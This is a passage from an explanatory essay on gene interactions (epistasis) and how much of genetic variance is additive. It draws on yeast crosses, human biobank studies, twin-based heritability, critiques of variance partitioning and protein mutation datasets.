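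| Frequency of an allele from one parent only | about 1/2 | about 1/8 |
| Additive variance | 9–70% (median 43%) | 38–76% |
| Pairwise interaction variance | 2–21% (median 9%) | no total estimated |
| All repeatable differences between strains | about 60% | 95–99% |
| Largest single interaction | 3.3% | 16.5% |

All the variances are percentages of the total variance in growth, but the totals include different amounts of measurement error. Cromie and colleagues averaged repeated measurements before calculating heritability, which removed much of that error. As a percentage of the repeatable variance alone, additive variance is about 70% for a typical trait in the two-parent cross and between 40% and 80% in the eight-parent cross. The results are therefore closer than they appear from the raw percentages.

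Bloom and colleagues had a 90% chance of detecting any interaction that accounted for 0.8% of the variance, so they were unlikely to miss strong interactions. They identified 205 interacting pairs that together explained about 40% of the pairwise variance. Most of the rest probably comes from many weaker pairs. They had chosen traits that seemed likely to involve interactions, so 9% may be too high for growth traits in general. Only 16 of the 205 pairs had no detectable additive effect at either locus, as would happen with an exclusive-or at an allele frequency of one half.

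Additive effects left more of the variance unexplained in the eight-parent cross. On ordinary rich medium, they accounted for only 38%, although nearly all of the variance was repeatable. When Cromie and colleagues allowed the loci in their additive models to interact, prediction hardly improved. They found significant interactions between more than half of all pairs of chromosomes, but these typically added only 1.5% to the variance explained. Interactions too weak to detect, or among three or more loci, could account for some of the unexplained variance.

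Part of the gap may not be epistasis. Bloom and colleagues warn that strains can differ repeatably for reasons other than gene interactions, so subtracting V_A from the repeatable variance can overstate V_I. Cromie and colleagues calculated narrow-sense heritability from markers with only two values, but eight parents can contribute up to eight versions of a gene. Two classes were not enough to describe the effects at 36 of their 349 loci, so the markers may have missed some additive variance.

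Allele frequencies also differ between the crosses, but we can't use them to predict which cross should have the larger additive share, because going from 1/2 to 1/8 raises the share for an exclusive-or and reduces it for an AND. The eight-parent cross has a more definite advantage in that it contains more combinations of alleles. The gene *GAL3* switches on the machinery for digesting galactose, and differences in it accounted for 42% of the variance in growth on that sugar. But they had no effect in strains with a set of digestive genes that one parent had acquired from another yeast species. An earlier panel of two-parent crosses included both the foreign genes and a broken *GAL3*, but never in the same cross, so the researchers could not have found the interaction however many offspring they measured.

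Some crosses in other organisms show much more non-additive variance. *Genome-Enabled Estimates of Additive and Nonadditive Genetic Variances* (2015) puts the non-additive part at 35% and the additive part at 30% in families of apple trees. These trees were first-generation offspring of crosses. Such offspring tend to have high heterozygosity, which favours interaction variance.

### Unrelated people

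Human geneticists can apply the same reasoning to unrelated people, who differ slightly in how much DNA they share. The corresponding differences for pairs of variants are far smaller because they are squared. If two people are more similar than average by 0.005, the value for pairs is 0.000025. Estimates of V_AA are therefore much less precise than estimates of V_A.

In 254,679 unrelated participants in the UK Biobank, a health and genetic database of about half a million volunteers, additive effects of common variants accounted for an average of 20.8% of the variance across 70 traits. Dominance accounted for 0.1% and additive-by-additive interactions for 5.5%. The interaction estimate was too imprecise to be significantly different from zero, and a useful one would require many millions of people. If 5.5% were correct, interactions would make up about a fifth of the variance explained by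 the three components together. The dominance estimate is much firmer, and two other analyses cited in *Beneath the surface of the sum*, one covering 1,060 traits, also found that dominance accounted for close to zero on average.

Testing pairs of variants can rule out strong interactions between them even when the total interaction variance is uncertain. Researchers at the genetic testing company 23andMe tested all 564,453 pairs of 1,063 common variants for interactions affecting height in about 3.6 million people. The variants had clear additive effects, averaging 1.7 millimetres per copy. No interaction was significant after correction for the number of tests. The study had 80% power to detect an interaction of 1.1 millimetres between alleles with frequencies above 5%, or 2.4 millimetres between alleles with frequencies above 1%.

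The height data also provide evidence against many weak interactions among these variants. Only 69 pairs passed a looser threshold, and about 56 would be expected to pass by chance. If interactions spread evenly across all the pairs had accounted for even 5% of the variance in height, several hundred pairs should have passed. But the search left out rare variants and any common variants without a detectable additive effect, so it would have missed pairs of variants that affect height only in combination and have average effects close to zero.

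Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of tests by asking whether a variant's effect depends on the rest of the genome as a whole, which is called *marginal epistasis*. Their method pools a variant's interactions with hundreds of thousands of others, so it can detect their combined effect even when each is too weak to find alone. Across 53 traits in about 300,000 people, they found 16 significant signals in 12 traits. UCLA Health's *Researchers develop a new computational tool* reports that several of the signals also appeared in an independent dataset.

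The 2023 preprint of this work, *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic epistasis*, reports 15,601 tests, so about one in a thousand was positive. For those 16 variants, each variant's interactions accounted for an average of 12 times as much variance as its own additive effect. Such estimates tend to be too high, because a variant is more likely to pass a strict threshold if chance has exaggerated its effect. In simulations, the method had at least 90% power when a variant's interactions accounted for 0.5% of the variance in a trait. Smaller contributions could still add up. The tests covered an average of 294 variants per trait, and if the interactions of each accounted for 0.1%, the total would be 29%, or about 15% if every interaction were between two tested variants and therefore counted twice.

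Other studies have looked for interactions with a particular structure. *A scalable adaptive quadratic kernel method for interpretable epistasis analysis* (2024) tests for interactions between variants within the same gene. Across 9,515 genes and 52 traits, it found 32 significant gene-trait pairs, in which the interactions accounted for about as much variance as the gene's additive effects. Sheppard (2021), in *A model and test for coordinated polygenic epistasis in complex traits*, looked for interactions that systematically strengthen or weaken the additive effects, as might happen if they arise between whole pathways. The test was positive for 18 of 26 traits. It is sensitive because many weak interactions with the same tendency add up, but a positive result does not show how much variance they cause.

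### When markers create or hide interactions

Most human studies measure a selection of variants and rely on linkage disequilibrium to pick up the effects of others nearby. Suppose an unmeasured variant raises a trait by itself, and occurs only on chromosomes that carry allele A at one measured locus and allele B at another. The combination of A and B then predicts the trait better than the sum of their separate effects, so a researcher would find an interaction between them even though neither affects the trait.

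This problem contributed to the retraction of a 2014 *Nature* paper led by Gibran Hemani, which had reported many interactions affecting gene activity. According to *Beneath the surface of the sum*, the apparent interactions came largely from imperfect measurement of the causal variants and from inflated test statistics.

A similar dispute arose over a method by Smith and colleagues that extends *LD score regression*. Variants correlated with many neighbours tend to show stronger associations with a trait, and LD score regression uses this pattern to estimate additive variance. Smith and colleagues added a second score for interactions between nearby variants, which raised the estimated heritability of height in the UK Biobank from 37% to 48%. The interaction term was significant for all 25 traits they examined there, and for 23 of the 25 in a Japanese database.

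One of the reviewers' two main objections to the paper by Smith and colleagues was that its method did not divide the variance in the standard way. The standard division includes an interaction's contribution to the average effects in the additive variance, V_A. In one reviewer's example with two variants, the standard V_A was therefore larger than the variance the method counted as additive.

The second objection was that ordinary LD score regression often underestimates V_A, so the new term might be capturing additive variance that the old method missed. Smith and colleagues also ran an analysis with 97 additional annotations, which describe features of different parts of the genome. In that analysis, the estimate for height was 43% without the interaction term and 47% with it, and the term was no longer significant for any of the 25 traits. The reviewer concluded that the study had detected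 no statistically significant epistasis, but later agreed that the method's standard errors were too cautious. The published paper includes both analyses and recommends using the annotations. The method covers only variants close to one another, so it doesn't show how much variance comes from interactions across the genome.

Imperfect markers can also hide real interactions. A marker that has a squared correlation r² with a causal variant captures a fraction r² of that variant's additive variance. For an additive-by-additive interaction between distant loci, two markers capture a fraction of the variance equal to the product of their r² values. If r² is 0.5 at both loci, the markers capture half of the additive variance but only a quarter of the interaction variance. Hemani and colleagues showed in 2013 that some other patterns of epistasis begin to look entirely additive as the correlation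 between marker and causal variant weakens. A study that relies on imperfect markers will overstate the additive share of genetic variance.

### Phantom heritability

The variants that researchers have identified usually account for less variance than twin studies attribute to genes. Geneticists call the shortfall *missing heritability*. Or Zuk and colleagues argued in 2012 that some of it might never have existed. As Rovaris, Mota and colleagues (2013), in *Approaching “Phantom Heritability” in Psychiatry by Hypothesis-Driven Gene–Gene Interactions*, explain, the proportion of heritability accounted for is

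additive variance from known variants / additive variance from all variants.

Researchers don't know the denominator, so they estimate it from data on relatives. If interactions inflate that estimate, some heritability will appear to be missing even after every variant is known. This apparent gap is called *phantom heritability*.

Twin studies estimate heritability as 2(r_MZ − r_DZ), which equals V_A + 1.5(V_D + V_AA) by the formulas for the two correlations. The method therefore counts pairwise epistatic variance one and a half times and treats all of it as additive. It also underestimates shared environmental variance by half the epistatic variance.

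Zuk and colleagues illustrated the problem with a *limiting-pathway model*, in which a trait depends only on whichever of several pathways has the lowest value. Each pathway is the sum of many small genetic and environmental effects. A change in one pathway does not affect the trait while another is limiting, so genes in different pathways interact even though each pathway is additive.

Suppose two independent pathways have normally distributed values, each with a heritability of 50% and no shared environment. The correlation is then 0.43 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins. The twin estimate of heritability is 46%, but the true narrow-sense heritability is 37%. Even if researchers identified every variant, a fifth of the apparent heritability would still be missing. This discrepancy would be hard to detect from the twin data, because the correlation for identical twins is only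 0.03 more than twice the correlation for fraternal twins.

Stringer, Derks and colleagues (2013) simulated the limiting pathway model in *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis*. According to *Beneath the surface of the sum*, the simulations showed that at realistic twin correlations, a very large phantom heritability usually requires a large shared-environment effect. A model with four pathways would fit the school performance data with a narrow-sense heritability of 20–40% and a shared-environment effect of 40–60%.

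Estimates from whole-genome sequences can help because they include rare variants and do not depend on twins. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* (2025) compares them with twin estimates of heritability. For height, the sequence estimate is about 70% and the twin estimate about 80%, so phantom heritability can be only a small part of the twin estimate. For body mass index, the estimates are about 30% and 70%, although the twin data appear almost purely additive. If pairwise epistasis accounted for 27% of the variance and shared environment for 13%, together they would explain the gap, and they would nearly cancel in r_MZ − 2r_DZ, so the twin data would still look additive. But the same gap could arise if identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins, so it is not direct evidence of epistasis.

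### Rare variants

Interactions between rare variants are especially hard to find because so few people carry the combination. If two independent alleles each have a frequency of one in a thousand, we would expect only about 1.6 people in a sample of 400,000 to carry both. Failing to find an interaction in that sample would therefore be almost no evidence that none exists.

Lassen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale*, made the problem easier by combining all the rare damaging variants in a gene and comparing people with zero, one or two damaged copies. In 21 cases, damage to a gene clearly reduced the blood level of the protein it encodes, and in six of these the effect of two damaged copies differed significantly from twice the effect of one. These departures from additivity are dominance, not interaction between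 loci. They occur at a substantial minority of the genes for which the study had enough people to test for them, even though common variants show almost no dominance variance.

To study interactions between rare and common variants, researchers can add up the estimated effects of the common variants on a trait, giving a *polygenic score*, and test whether the score has the same effect in people who carry a rare, harmful variant. *Beneath the surface of the sum* describes several such tests, and the results look additive. In a 2024 study by Kingdom and colleagues, people with damaging variants in genes linked to developmental delay scored about 0.17 standard deviations lower on a reasoning test. The effect of the rare variants was similar at all levels of the polygenic score for education, and carriers above the 70th percentile of that score did about average on the test.

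Fahed and colleagues found a similar pattern for breast cancer in 2020. An increase of one standard deviation in the polygenic score multiplied the odds of the disease by 1.44 in carriers of high-risk variants and by 1.57 in other women, which is roughly additive on the log-odds scale. But the 95% confidence interval for carriers was 1.19 to 1.74, so the score's effect on log odds in carriers could be anywhere from about 40% to 120% of its effect in other women. A polygenic score would also miss interactions that cancel out. If a rare variant strengthened the effects of some common variants and weakened those of others, the score could have the same overall effect in carriers and non-carriers.

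## Does a large additive share show that genes act additively?

Most traits that geneticists have measured have a large additive share, and some geneticists have concluded from this that the genes behind them mostly act additively. Huang and Mackay (2016) argue in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred* that this does not follow. The usual regression fits the additive terms first, and fitting another kind of term first could make additive gene action look unimportant in the same data.

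### The order of fitting

Suppose that plants with no copies of an allele A are 100 cm tall, plants with one copy are 115 cm and plants with two copies are 120 cm. A and the alternative allele a are equally common, and the plants mate at random. We can fit these heights with an additive term or with a dominance term:

| Copies of A | Share of plants | Height (cm) | Additive fit | Dominance fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
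| 0 | 25% | 100 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 50% | 115 | 112.5 | 116.7 |
| 2 | 25% | 120 | 122.5 | 116.7 |

The additive fit is the usual least-squares line. It accounts for 89% of the variance and leaves 11% as V_D. Huang and Mackay's dominance term distinguishes only between plants with and without A, so its fitted values are the means of those two groups. This term accounts for 93% of the variance and leaves 7% for the difference between one copy of A and two, which they call the "additive deviation". Both divisions add up to V_G, and nothing about the plants is a reason to prefer either one.

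Both terms fit well because they are correlated. If a has frequency q, the squared correlation between the number of copies of A and the presence of A is 2q/(1 + q). This is the share of the variance that the dominance term captures when gene action is perfectly additive, and that the additive term captures when A is completely dominant. At q = 0.9, the share is 95%.

For interactions between two loci, Huang and Mackay code the genotypes at each locus as −1, 0 and 1 and multiply the two codes. This product overlaps with the additive terms too. Let x and y be the two codes. If the allele coded as 1 in its pure form has frequency p at both loci, the mean code is m = 2p − 1, and

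xy = m² + m(x − m) + m(y − m) + (x − m)(y − m).

The second and third terms are additive. When p is 0.1, they make up 88% of the variance in the product, so most of this "interaction" term is additive. If a trait is the sum of two equal effects, one at each locus, the product captures 88% of the trait's variance when both alleles raise the trait. When one raises it and the other lowers it, the product captures none of the variance, because its two additive parts always have the same sign. The average of the two cases is 44%.

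### Simulated traits and human height

Huang and Mackay tested whether the overlap matters for traits with many loci. They simulated 5,000 individuals with 1,000 loci, drawing the allele frequencies from the U-shaped distribution. Genes acted additively in some simulations, with complete dominance in others, and through interactions within 500 pairs of loci in the rest. Broad-sense heritability was always 0.5. They then used a *mixed model*, which compares how similar individuals are under a given coding with how similar their traits are, to estimate how much variance each coding explained.

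A coding that matched the gene action captured all of the genetic variance, but a mismatched coding still almost always captured more than 40% of it, even when Huang and Mackay chose the dominant alleles or the interacting pairs at random.

They repeated the analysis for height in 5,497 unrelated people of European ancestry from a diabetes study. For the dominance coding, they assumed that the rarer allele at each marker was recessive, and for the interaction coding, they paired markers at random. Both codings explained a substantial fraction of the variance in height, and both point estimates were larger than the one for V_A. By a common rule of thumb, an estimate of V_A from a sample of this size has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the ranking of the three estimates means little. The substantial estimate for random pairs is more informative. There is no reason to think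 that markers paired by chance are the ones that interact, so the interaction term probably picked up variance through its overlap with other effects.

If a large V_A showed that interactions were unimportant, these results would show by the same reasoning that additive gene action is unimportant. Huang and Mackay reject both conclusions. They also say the only practical use of their alternative codings is to expose the fallacy.

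### Does the additive coding have a special claim?

Of the three codings in the simulations, the additive one captured the most variance when the coding did not match the gene action. Huang and Mackay think this is because the other two require prior knowledge. A dominance coding has to specify which allele is dominant, and an interaction coding has to specify which loci interact. An additive coding needs neither, since swapping the labels of two alleles only reverses the sign of the slope. It also has more freedom to fit the data, because it has one coefficient for each locus, while an interaction coding with 500 pairs has only one for every two loci.

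An additive regression also fits equally well when a constant is added to a marker's genotype codes, but a model built only from products may not. *Genomic prediction with epistasis models* explains that a product is zero whenever either code is zero, so heterozygotes never contribute to an interaction under the codes −1, 0 and 1, and one of the homozygotes never does under 0, 1 and 2. Martini, Rosales and colleagues (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, give an example with five individuals and two markers. With both additive terms in an ordinary regression, the estimated interaction was −1.14 whether or not they centred the codes on their means. When they left out one additive term, the estimate was −0.01 with the original codes and −1.16 with the centred ones.

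Geneticists can remove the order-of-fitting problem by choosing uncorrelated, or *orthogonal*, terms. If we subtract the mean from each code before multiplying, only the last term of the expansion remains, and it is uncorrelated with both additive terms when the loci are independent. *Dominance and epistatic genetic variances for litter size in pigs* describes a model of this kind, in which the additive effects keep the same definition when dominance or epistasis is added.

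But centring still involves a choice, now in how the terms are defined rather than in the order they are fitted. It counts as interaction only what the additive terms cannot explain, just as fitting the additive terms first does. *Beneath the surface of the sum* makes the related objection that centred interactions are statistically convenient but harder to interpret, because no biological process centres genotypes on the population mean.

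Linkage disequilibrium can cause the same problem even with these codings. *Improvement of genomic prediction in advanced wheat breeding lines* reports that adding a pairwise interaction term reduced the estimated additive variance by 58.4%. The likely causes were correlations between loci and the use of markers in place of the causal variants.

The additive coding is therefore a sensible default when we know nothing about the loci. But its advantages come from how little we have to specify, and they would be the same even if every gene in the organism interacted.

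### What breeders need from V_A

The strongest defence of V_A is that it predicts how fast a trait changes under selection. Crow (2010), in *On epistasis*, contrasts geneticists who study development with breeders. Those who study development look for individual genes, often with large effects, and value interactions as clues to how the genes work. Breeders work with traits that depend on many genes, and have traditionally treated epistasis as a nuisance. Crow argues that breeders are right to ignore it, because a population under selection soon reaches a state in which additive variance determines how fast the trait changes.

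The reason is that parents pass on single alleles more reliably than combinations. If V_P is the total variance in the trait and the loci are unlinked, Mäki-Tanila and Hill give the regression of offspring on the average of their parents as

(V_A + V_AA/2 + …)/V_P,

where the dots stand for interactions among three or more loci. For grandparents, the coefficient of V_AA is a quarter instead of a half. Half of what selection gains from pairwise interactions therefore disappears in the next generation, as recombination breaks up the favourable combinations.

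Suppose V_A is 40% of a trait's total variance and V_AA is 10%, and in each generation a breeder chooses parents that average 10 units above the mean. Additive variance contributes 4 units of progress per generation. Pairwise interactions contribute 0.5 units in the first generation, but because half of each gain is lost in every later generation, their total contribution never exceeds 1 unit. If the variances stay the same, the trait will have risen by 41 units after ten generations. A formula with V_A alone predicts 40, and one that adds the epistatic gain in every generation predicts 45. The simpler formula becomes the more accurate one in the fourth generation. This fits Crow's judgement that epistatic terms in prediction formulae are "likely to do more harm than good".

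Hill and colleagues make a similar case for livestock and crops. They point out that epistasis can inflate heritability estimates based on relatives, but not those based on the response to selection, which reach 50% for traits such as the fat content of mice. They think straightforward selection on additive variation is still the best strategy for breeders.

The defence holds only under certain conditions. *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition* (Neher and Shraiman, 2009) shows that selection can shift from acting on single alleles to acting on whole genotypes when epistasis is strong relative to recombination. The breeder's approach is better supported when many genes affect a trait. *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* (Barton, 2017) finds that selection has a negligible effect on the genetic variance even when genes interact, provided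 there are enough loci that selection on each is weak relative to genetic drift. Hansen and others dispute whether epistasis can be ignored over many generations of selection.

Huang and Mackay accept V_A as a tool for predicting the response to selection and the resemblance between relatives, but object to using it to infer gene action. If a disease occurs only in people with a particular combination of alleles, a doctor needs to know the combination, even if parents rarely pass it on intact. Mäki-Tanila and Hill make the same distinction for animal breeding, noting that a machine-learning model that includes interactions could identify the animals with the best offspring yet fail to identify those with the best grandoffspring.

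Some of Huang and Mackay's criticisms therefore don't apply to the people they criticize. They fault Crow for ignoring the contribution of epistasis to V_A, but the breeder's formula works the same way whatever produced V_A. They also see an inconsistency in Mäki-Tanila and Hill's view that epistasis contributes substantially to additive variance but need not contribute much genetic variation. The two claims are consistent if "genetic variation" here means epistatic variance, since interactions can increase V_A while leaving V_I small. Hill and colleagues did not infer additive gene action either. They proposed that V_A could be large because interactions are rare or because extreme allele frequencies hide them, and their calculations supported the second explanation. The criticism applies better to an earlier yeast study in which, according to Huang and Mackay, Bloom and colleagues treated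 a small gap between broad-sense and narrow-sense heritability as evidence of little epistasis.

### Analysing variance and analysing causes

Richard Lewontin had separated the two questions decades earlier, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). He was writing about genes and environments, when psychologists were using heritability to argue about the causes of differences in IQ, but his reasoning also applies to two genes. In his example, if two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks, because no part of the wall is the work of one man alone.

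An analysis of variance avoids this difficulty by instead measuring how far individuals differ from the population mean, and how much of that difference is associated with differences in each factor. Lewontin called the result a *local analysis* because it depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains. A gene may contribute little variance because it has little effect on the trait or because nearly everyone has the same version of it, and we can't tell which from the variance component alone.

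Lewontin also warned against assuming that removing one source of variation will reduce the total variance. In the pigment example, when A and B both have a frequency of 0.5, the average effect of the second locus accounts for a third of the genetic variance. Yet if a breeder gave every plant a working second enzyme, the variance would rise from 0.1875 to 0.25, because the first locus would then make a difference in every plant.

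According to Lewontin, the analysis of variance can recover how causes work only if their effects add up. Each factor then makes the same difference in every context, so the make-up of the population does not matter. He thought this was why researchers so often assumed additivity, and he criticised several of their reasons for doing so. One was that an additive model is the simplest and should be preferred without evidence. Another was that interactions had been small in a particular population, which is circular if that population covers only a narrow range of conditions.

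Lewontin also rejected an argument that Crow would make 36 years later. Crow held that genes with smaller effects are more nearly additive, for the same reason that the first term of a Taylor series gives a good estimate. (A Taylor series approximates a smooth function near a chosen point, and its first term is a straight line.) Lewontin objected that such an approximation is only meant to hold near that point, here the population mean. A breeder forecasting the next generation can accept this limitation, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what would happen if a gene were disabled or if two rare alleles came together.

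Even near the mean, a trait can be non-additive when each gene has only a small effect. Suppose the trait is a smooth function of the sum of the gene effects. If we double the number of loci and halve the variance that each contributes, the variance from each pairwise interaction falls to about a quarter, but there are about four times as many pairs, so the additive share stays about the same. That share depends on how sharply the function curves over the range of sums found in the population.

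Lewontin's alternative was to study the *norm of reaction*, a table of the trait values that each genotype produces in each environment. This table plays the same role as the table of genotypic values for two loci. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between effects on a trait and the measurable factors that produce those effects, and so make it look easier than it is to infer a trait's causes from differences in the trait.

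### How much evidence does a large additive share provide?

If a population contained every genotype, an additive share of exactly 100% would prove that the table of genotypic values was additive. Real estimates are never that exact, so it is useful to compare how likely a large share is if genes act additively with how likely it is if they do not.

In natural populations, additive and non-additive gene action produce similar additive shares. Under the U-shaped distribution of allele frequencies, additive-by-additive interactions, complete dominance, and pairs of complementary or duplicate genes all gave additive shares between 75% and 92%. Few studies could distinguish 92% from 100%, so a large share is only weak evidence that genes act additively.

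Crosses between inbred lines are a better test because their allele frequencies are 0.5, and at that frequency none of these four kinds of gene action gives an additive share above 67%. A share close to 100% in a cross would rule out all four as the main source of variance. But it would not rule out many interactions that mostly have the same sign, which can produce a high additive share even at this frequency.

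Geneticists can also compare populations of the same species. If extreme allele frequencies hide interactions, the additive share should be lower in crosses between inbred lines than in randomly mating populations. Hill and colleagues made this comparison for maize, using a summary of several dozen studies. Additive variance averaged 57% of the combined additive and dominance variance in randomly mating populations, and 50% in the second generation of crosses. The difference is in the expected direction, but they considered the results inconclusive. The evidence on epistasis was also unclear, since one large study of maize crosses found a substantial amount and another found almost none.

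The monkeyflower study, *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, gives more direct evidence that V_A can contain the effects of interactions. Epistasis increased the additive variance on average for most traits, although it reduced that variance at certain combinations of allele frequencies. A breeder could use all of the additive variance, but it does not measure how much the genes do independently.

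Huang and Mackay conclude that geneticists can settle the dispute only by identifying the loci and testing how each one acts, for example by editing genes in a fixed genetic background. Lassen and colleagues tested individual genes for dominance, using natural variants instead of editing genes. They examined 1,952 genes and 55 traits in 395,517 people, and did not require a gene to have an additive effect before they tested it. Of more than 107,000 combinations of gene and trait, 11 departed significantly from additivity, involving six genes. The true number could be much larger, because the threshold for significance was strict and, for some genes, as few as five people had two damaged copies.

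## Does an interaction depend on the reference point and the scale of measurement?

Huang and Mackay want geneticists to edit genes in a fixed genetic background, but researchers must choose that background, and the same edit can have different effects in different strains. They must also choose a scale for measuring the trait, such as the amount of pigment or its logarithm. Either choice can change the interactions they find, although some interactions remain under every choice.

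### One table from different starting points

A functional description starts from one genotype, the *reference*, and treats every other genotype as the reference plus a set of changes. Take ab as the reference in the pigment table, and let x and y again be 1 for plants with A and B and 0 for plants without them. Then

G = g₀ + g₁x + g₂y + g₁₂xy.

Here g₀ is the value of the reference, g₁ and g₂ are the effects of each change alone, and g₁₂ is the interaction term. In the pigment table, g₀, g₁ and g₂ are 0 and g₁₂ is 1. With more loci there are also terms for triples, quadruples and so on. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) explains that n loci with two alleles each have 2ⁿ genotypes and 2ⁿ terms, so we can always recover the genotypic values exactly from the terms.

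A statistical description starts from the population mean instead. To convert one into the other, write x as p + (x − p) and y as q + (y − q), then collect the terms. If the loci are independent,

mean = g₀ + g₁p + g₂q + g₁₂pq

average effect of A = g₁ + g₁₂q

average effect of B = g₂ + g₁₂p

and the interaction term is still g₁₂. If every plant is ab, p and q are both 0 and the formulas return g₀, g₁ and g₂. A reference genotype is therefore equivalent to a population with no variation. For the pigment table, the two descriptions give:

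| Starting point | Starting value | Effect of A | Effect of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plant Ab | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plant AB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Population, both frequencies 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Population, both frequencies 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Every row gives the same four genotypic values. To get from AB to ab, we subtract both effects and add the interaction, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. In the last population, an ab plant is 0.9 below the mean at each locus, and 0.81 − 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.81 is also 0. The starting value and the single-locus effects (which range from 0 to 1) change from row to row, but the interaction is always 1. Researchers who patch activations in a network also choose a reference point when they pick a clean or a corrupted prompt as the baseline.

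The size of an interaction term also depends on the numbers used to code the alleles. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, use −1 and +1. For a table like the pigment one, this coding makes the mean, both single-locus effects and the interaction all equal to 1/4. An interaction among k loci is 1/2ᵏ of its size when effects are averaged over equally common alleles.

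Thomas Hansen and Günter Wagner's *multilinear model* of 2001 is a more restricted functional description. Hansen explains that one genetic change can alter the effect of another, but only in proportion to its own effect. If two changes have effects u and v in the reference, together they add u + v + εuv, where ε measures the strength of the interaction. Starting from AB in the pigment table, u and v are −1 and ε is 1. Starting from ab, u and v are both 0, so no value of ε can produce the joint effect of one unit. In this model, the epistatic variance V_AA is approximately half of V_A² times an average of ε². Because ε is squared, interactions that strengthen other effects and interactions that weaken them can produce the same epistatic variance.

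In 2007, José Álvarez-Castro and Örjan Carlborg combined the functional and statistical descriptions in a framework called NOIA, which lets geneticists convert estimates from one to the other. *How To Perform Meaningful Estimates of Genetic Effects* (Álvarez-Castro, Le Rouzic and Carlborg, 2008) used NOIA to estimate functional effects from real data. It also found that older statistical models, which assume ideal genotype proportions, can give substantially different estimates even when a sample departs from those proportions only by chance.

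### When a third mutation matters

With only two loci, a change of reference leaves the interaction term alone. With three, the pairwise interactions can change too. Poelwijk and colleagues illustrate this with a PDZ domain, a part of a protein that binds short stretches of other proteins. They analysed one mutation in the bound peptide, T-2F, and two in the domain itself, G330T and H372A, using the free energy of binding. Independent effects on this scale should add up, and a lower value means tighter binding. The measurements for the eight combinations give the following effects of T-2F:

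| Other mutations present | Effect of T-2F (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| None | +2.2 |
| G330T | −0.1 |
| H372A | −1.5 |
| G330T and H372A | −2.2 |

T-2F has an average effect of only −0.4, but a biochemist who started from the normal protein would conclude that it greatly weakens binding. The interaction between T-2F and H372A also depends on the background: it is −3.8 without G330T and −2.1 with it.

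Poelwijk and colleagues generally prefer the average because it describes what a mutation does across many related proteins. Here the average correctly shows that T-2F isn't harmful in general, but it is close to the actual effect in only one of the four backgrounds. They also warn against averaging over every possible sequence, because most combinations of mutations in a protein would not work and the average would have little to do with natural proteins.

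Functional effects estimated from a population also involve some averaging. *Contribution of genetic effects to genetic variance components with epistasis* (2009) points out that a genotypic value is a mean over the sampled individuals with that genotype. Individuals with the same genotype at two loci may differ at thousands of others. Only an experiment that holds the rest of the genome constant avoids averaging over these differences, and it measures the effects in that genome alone.

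### Which interactions can a change of scale remove?

Suppose that, in every genetic background, one mutation raises an enzyme's output by 10% and another raises it by 50%. If the output starts at 100 units, the single mutants produce 110 and 150, and the double mutant produces 165. The interaction term is 165 − 110 − 150 + 100 = 5 units. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Poelwijk and colleagues therefore ask researchers to define independent effects before measuring departures from independence. Thermodynamics provides such a definition for binding energies, but few traits have a comparable theory.

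In *global epistasis*, also called nonspecific epistasis, mutations add up in a hidden quantity s, and the trait is a curved function of s, not necessarily a logarithm. Take the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and two mutations that each add 2 to s. If s starts at −4, the trait goes from 0.02 to 0.12 with one mutation and to 0.50 with both, an interaction of +0.28. If s starts at 0, the trait goes from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.98, and the interaction is −0.28. Every pair of mutations in such a system can interact on the measured scale without any mechanism specific to that pair.

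Researchers can sometimes undo the curve by transforming the trait. An increasing transformation changes the distances between trait values but keeps their order. If A and B each raise the trait in both backgrounds, the double mutant has the highest value of the four genotypes, and we can stretch or shrink the distance to that value until the interaction disappears. If A raises the trait with b and lowers it with B, no increasing transformation can remove the interaction, because an additive effect has the same direction in every background. Geneticists call such a reversal *sign epistasis*. The effect of T-2F reverses in this way, and would do so on any scale that ranked the binding strengths in the same order. According to Hansen, the usual variance components cannot distinguish interactions that reverse the order of effects from those that preserve it.

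Some interactions cannot be removed by any increasing transformation, even without a reversal. In the pigment table, A has an effect with B but none with b, and two equal trait values stay equal under any transformation. Different pairs of loci can also require different transformations. Suppose the four genotypes for one pair have trait values of 0, 1, 1 and 3, and those for another pair have 0, 1, 1 and 1.5. An increasing transformation could make either table additive, but a transformation that made both additive would have to give 3 and 1.5 the same value, so it would not be increasing.

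A hidden quantity is more flexible than a transformation of the trait, because its curve can have flat sections. If A and B each add 1 to s, and a plant makes pigment only to the extent that s exceeds 1, the result is the pigment table. We cannot tell from the table alone whether the plant has two enzymes in sequence or a threshold on a sum. With no limit on the curve, a hidden sum could fit any set of trait values. For example, if the alleles at three loci added 1, 2 and 4 to s, all eight genotypes would have different totals, and we could draw a curve through any eight trait values. An additive explanation with a curve is informative only if the curve is much simpler than the data.

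### Twenty protein datasets

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, used a very simple curve. They reanalysed 20 experiments on antibodies, enzymes and other proteins, each covering between 32 and 160,000 possible sequences with changes at 3 to 16 sites. They defined the effect of an amino acid as the difference between the mean of all sequences that contain it and the mean of all sequences. Their S-shaped curve had two adjustable parameters, for the lowest and highest measurable values. The median shares of variance that the models explained in sequences left out of the fit were:

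| Terms in the model | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single amino acids | 59% | 91% |
| Singles and pairs | 87% | 96% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 95% | 98% |

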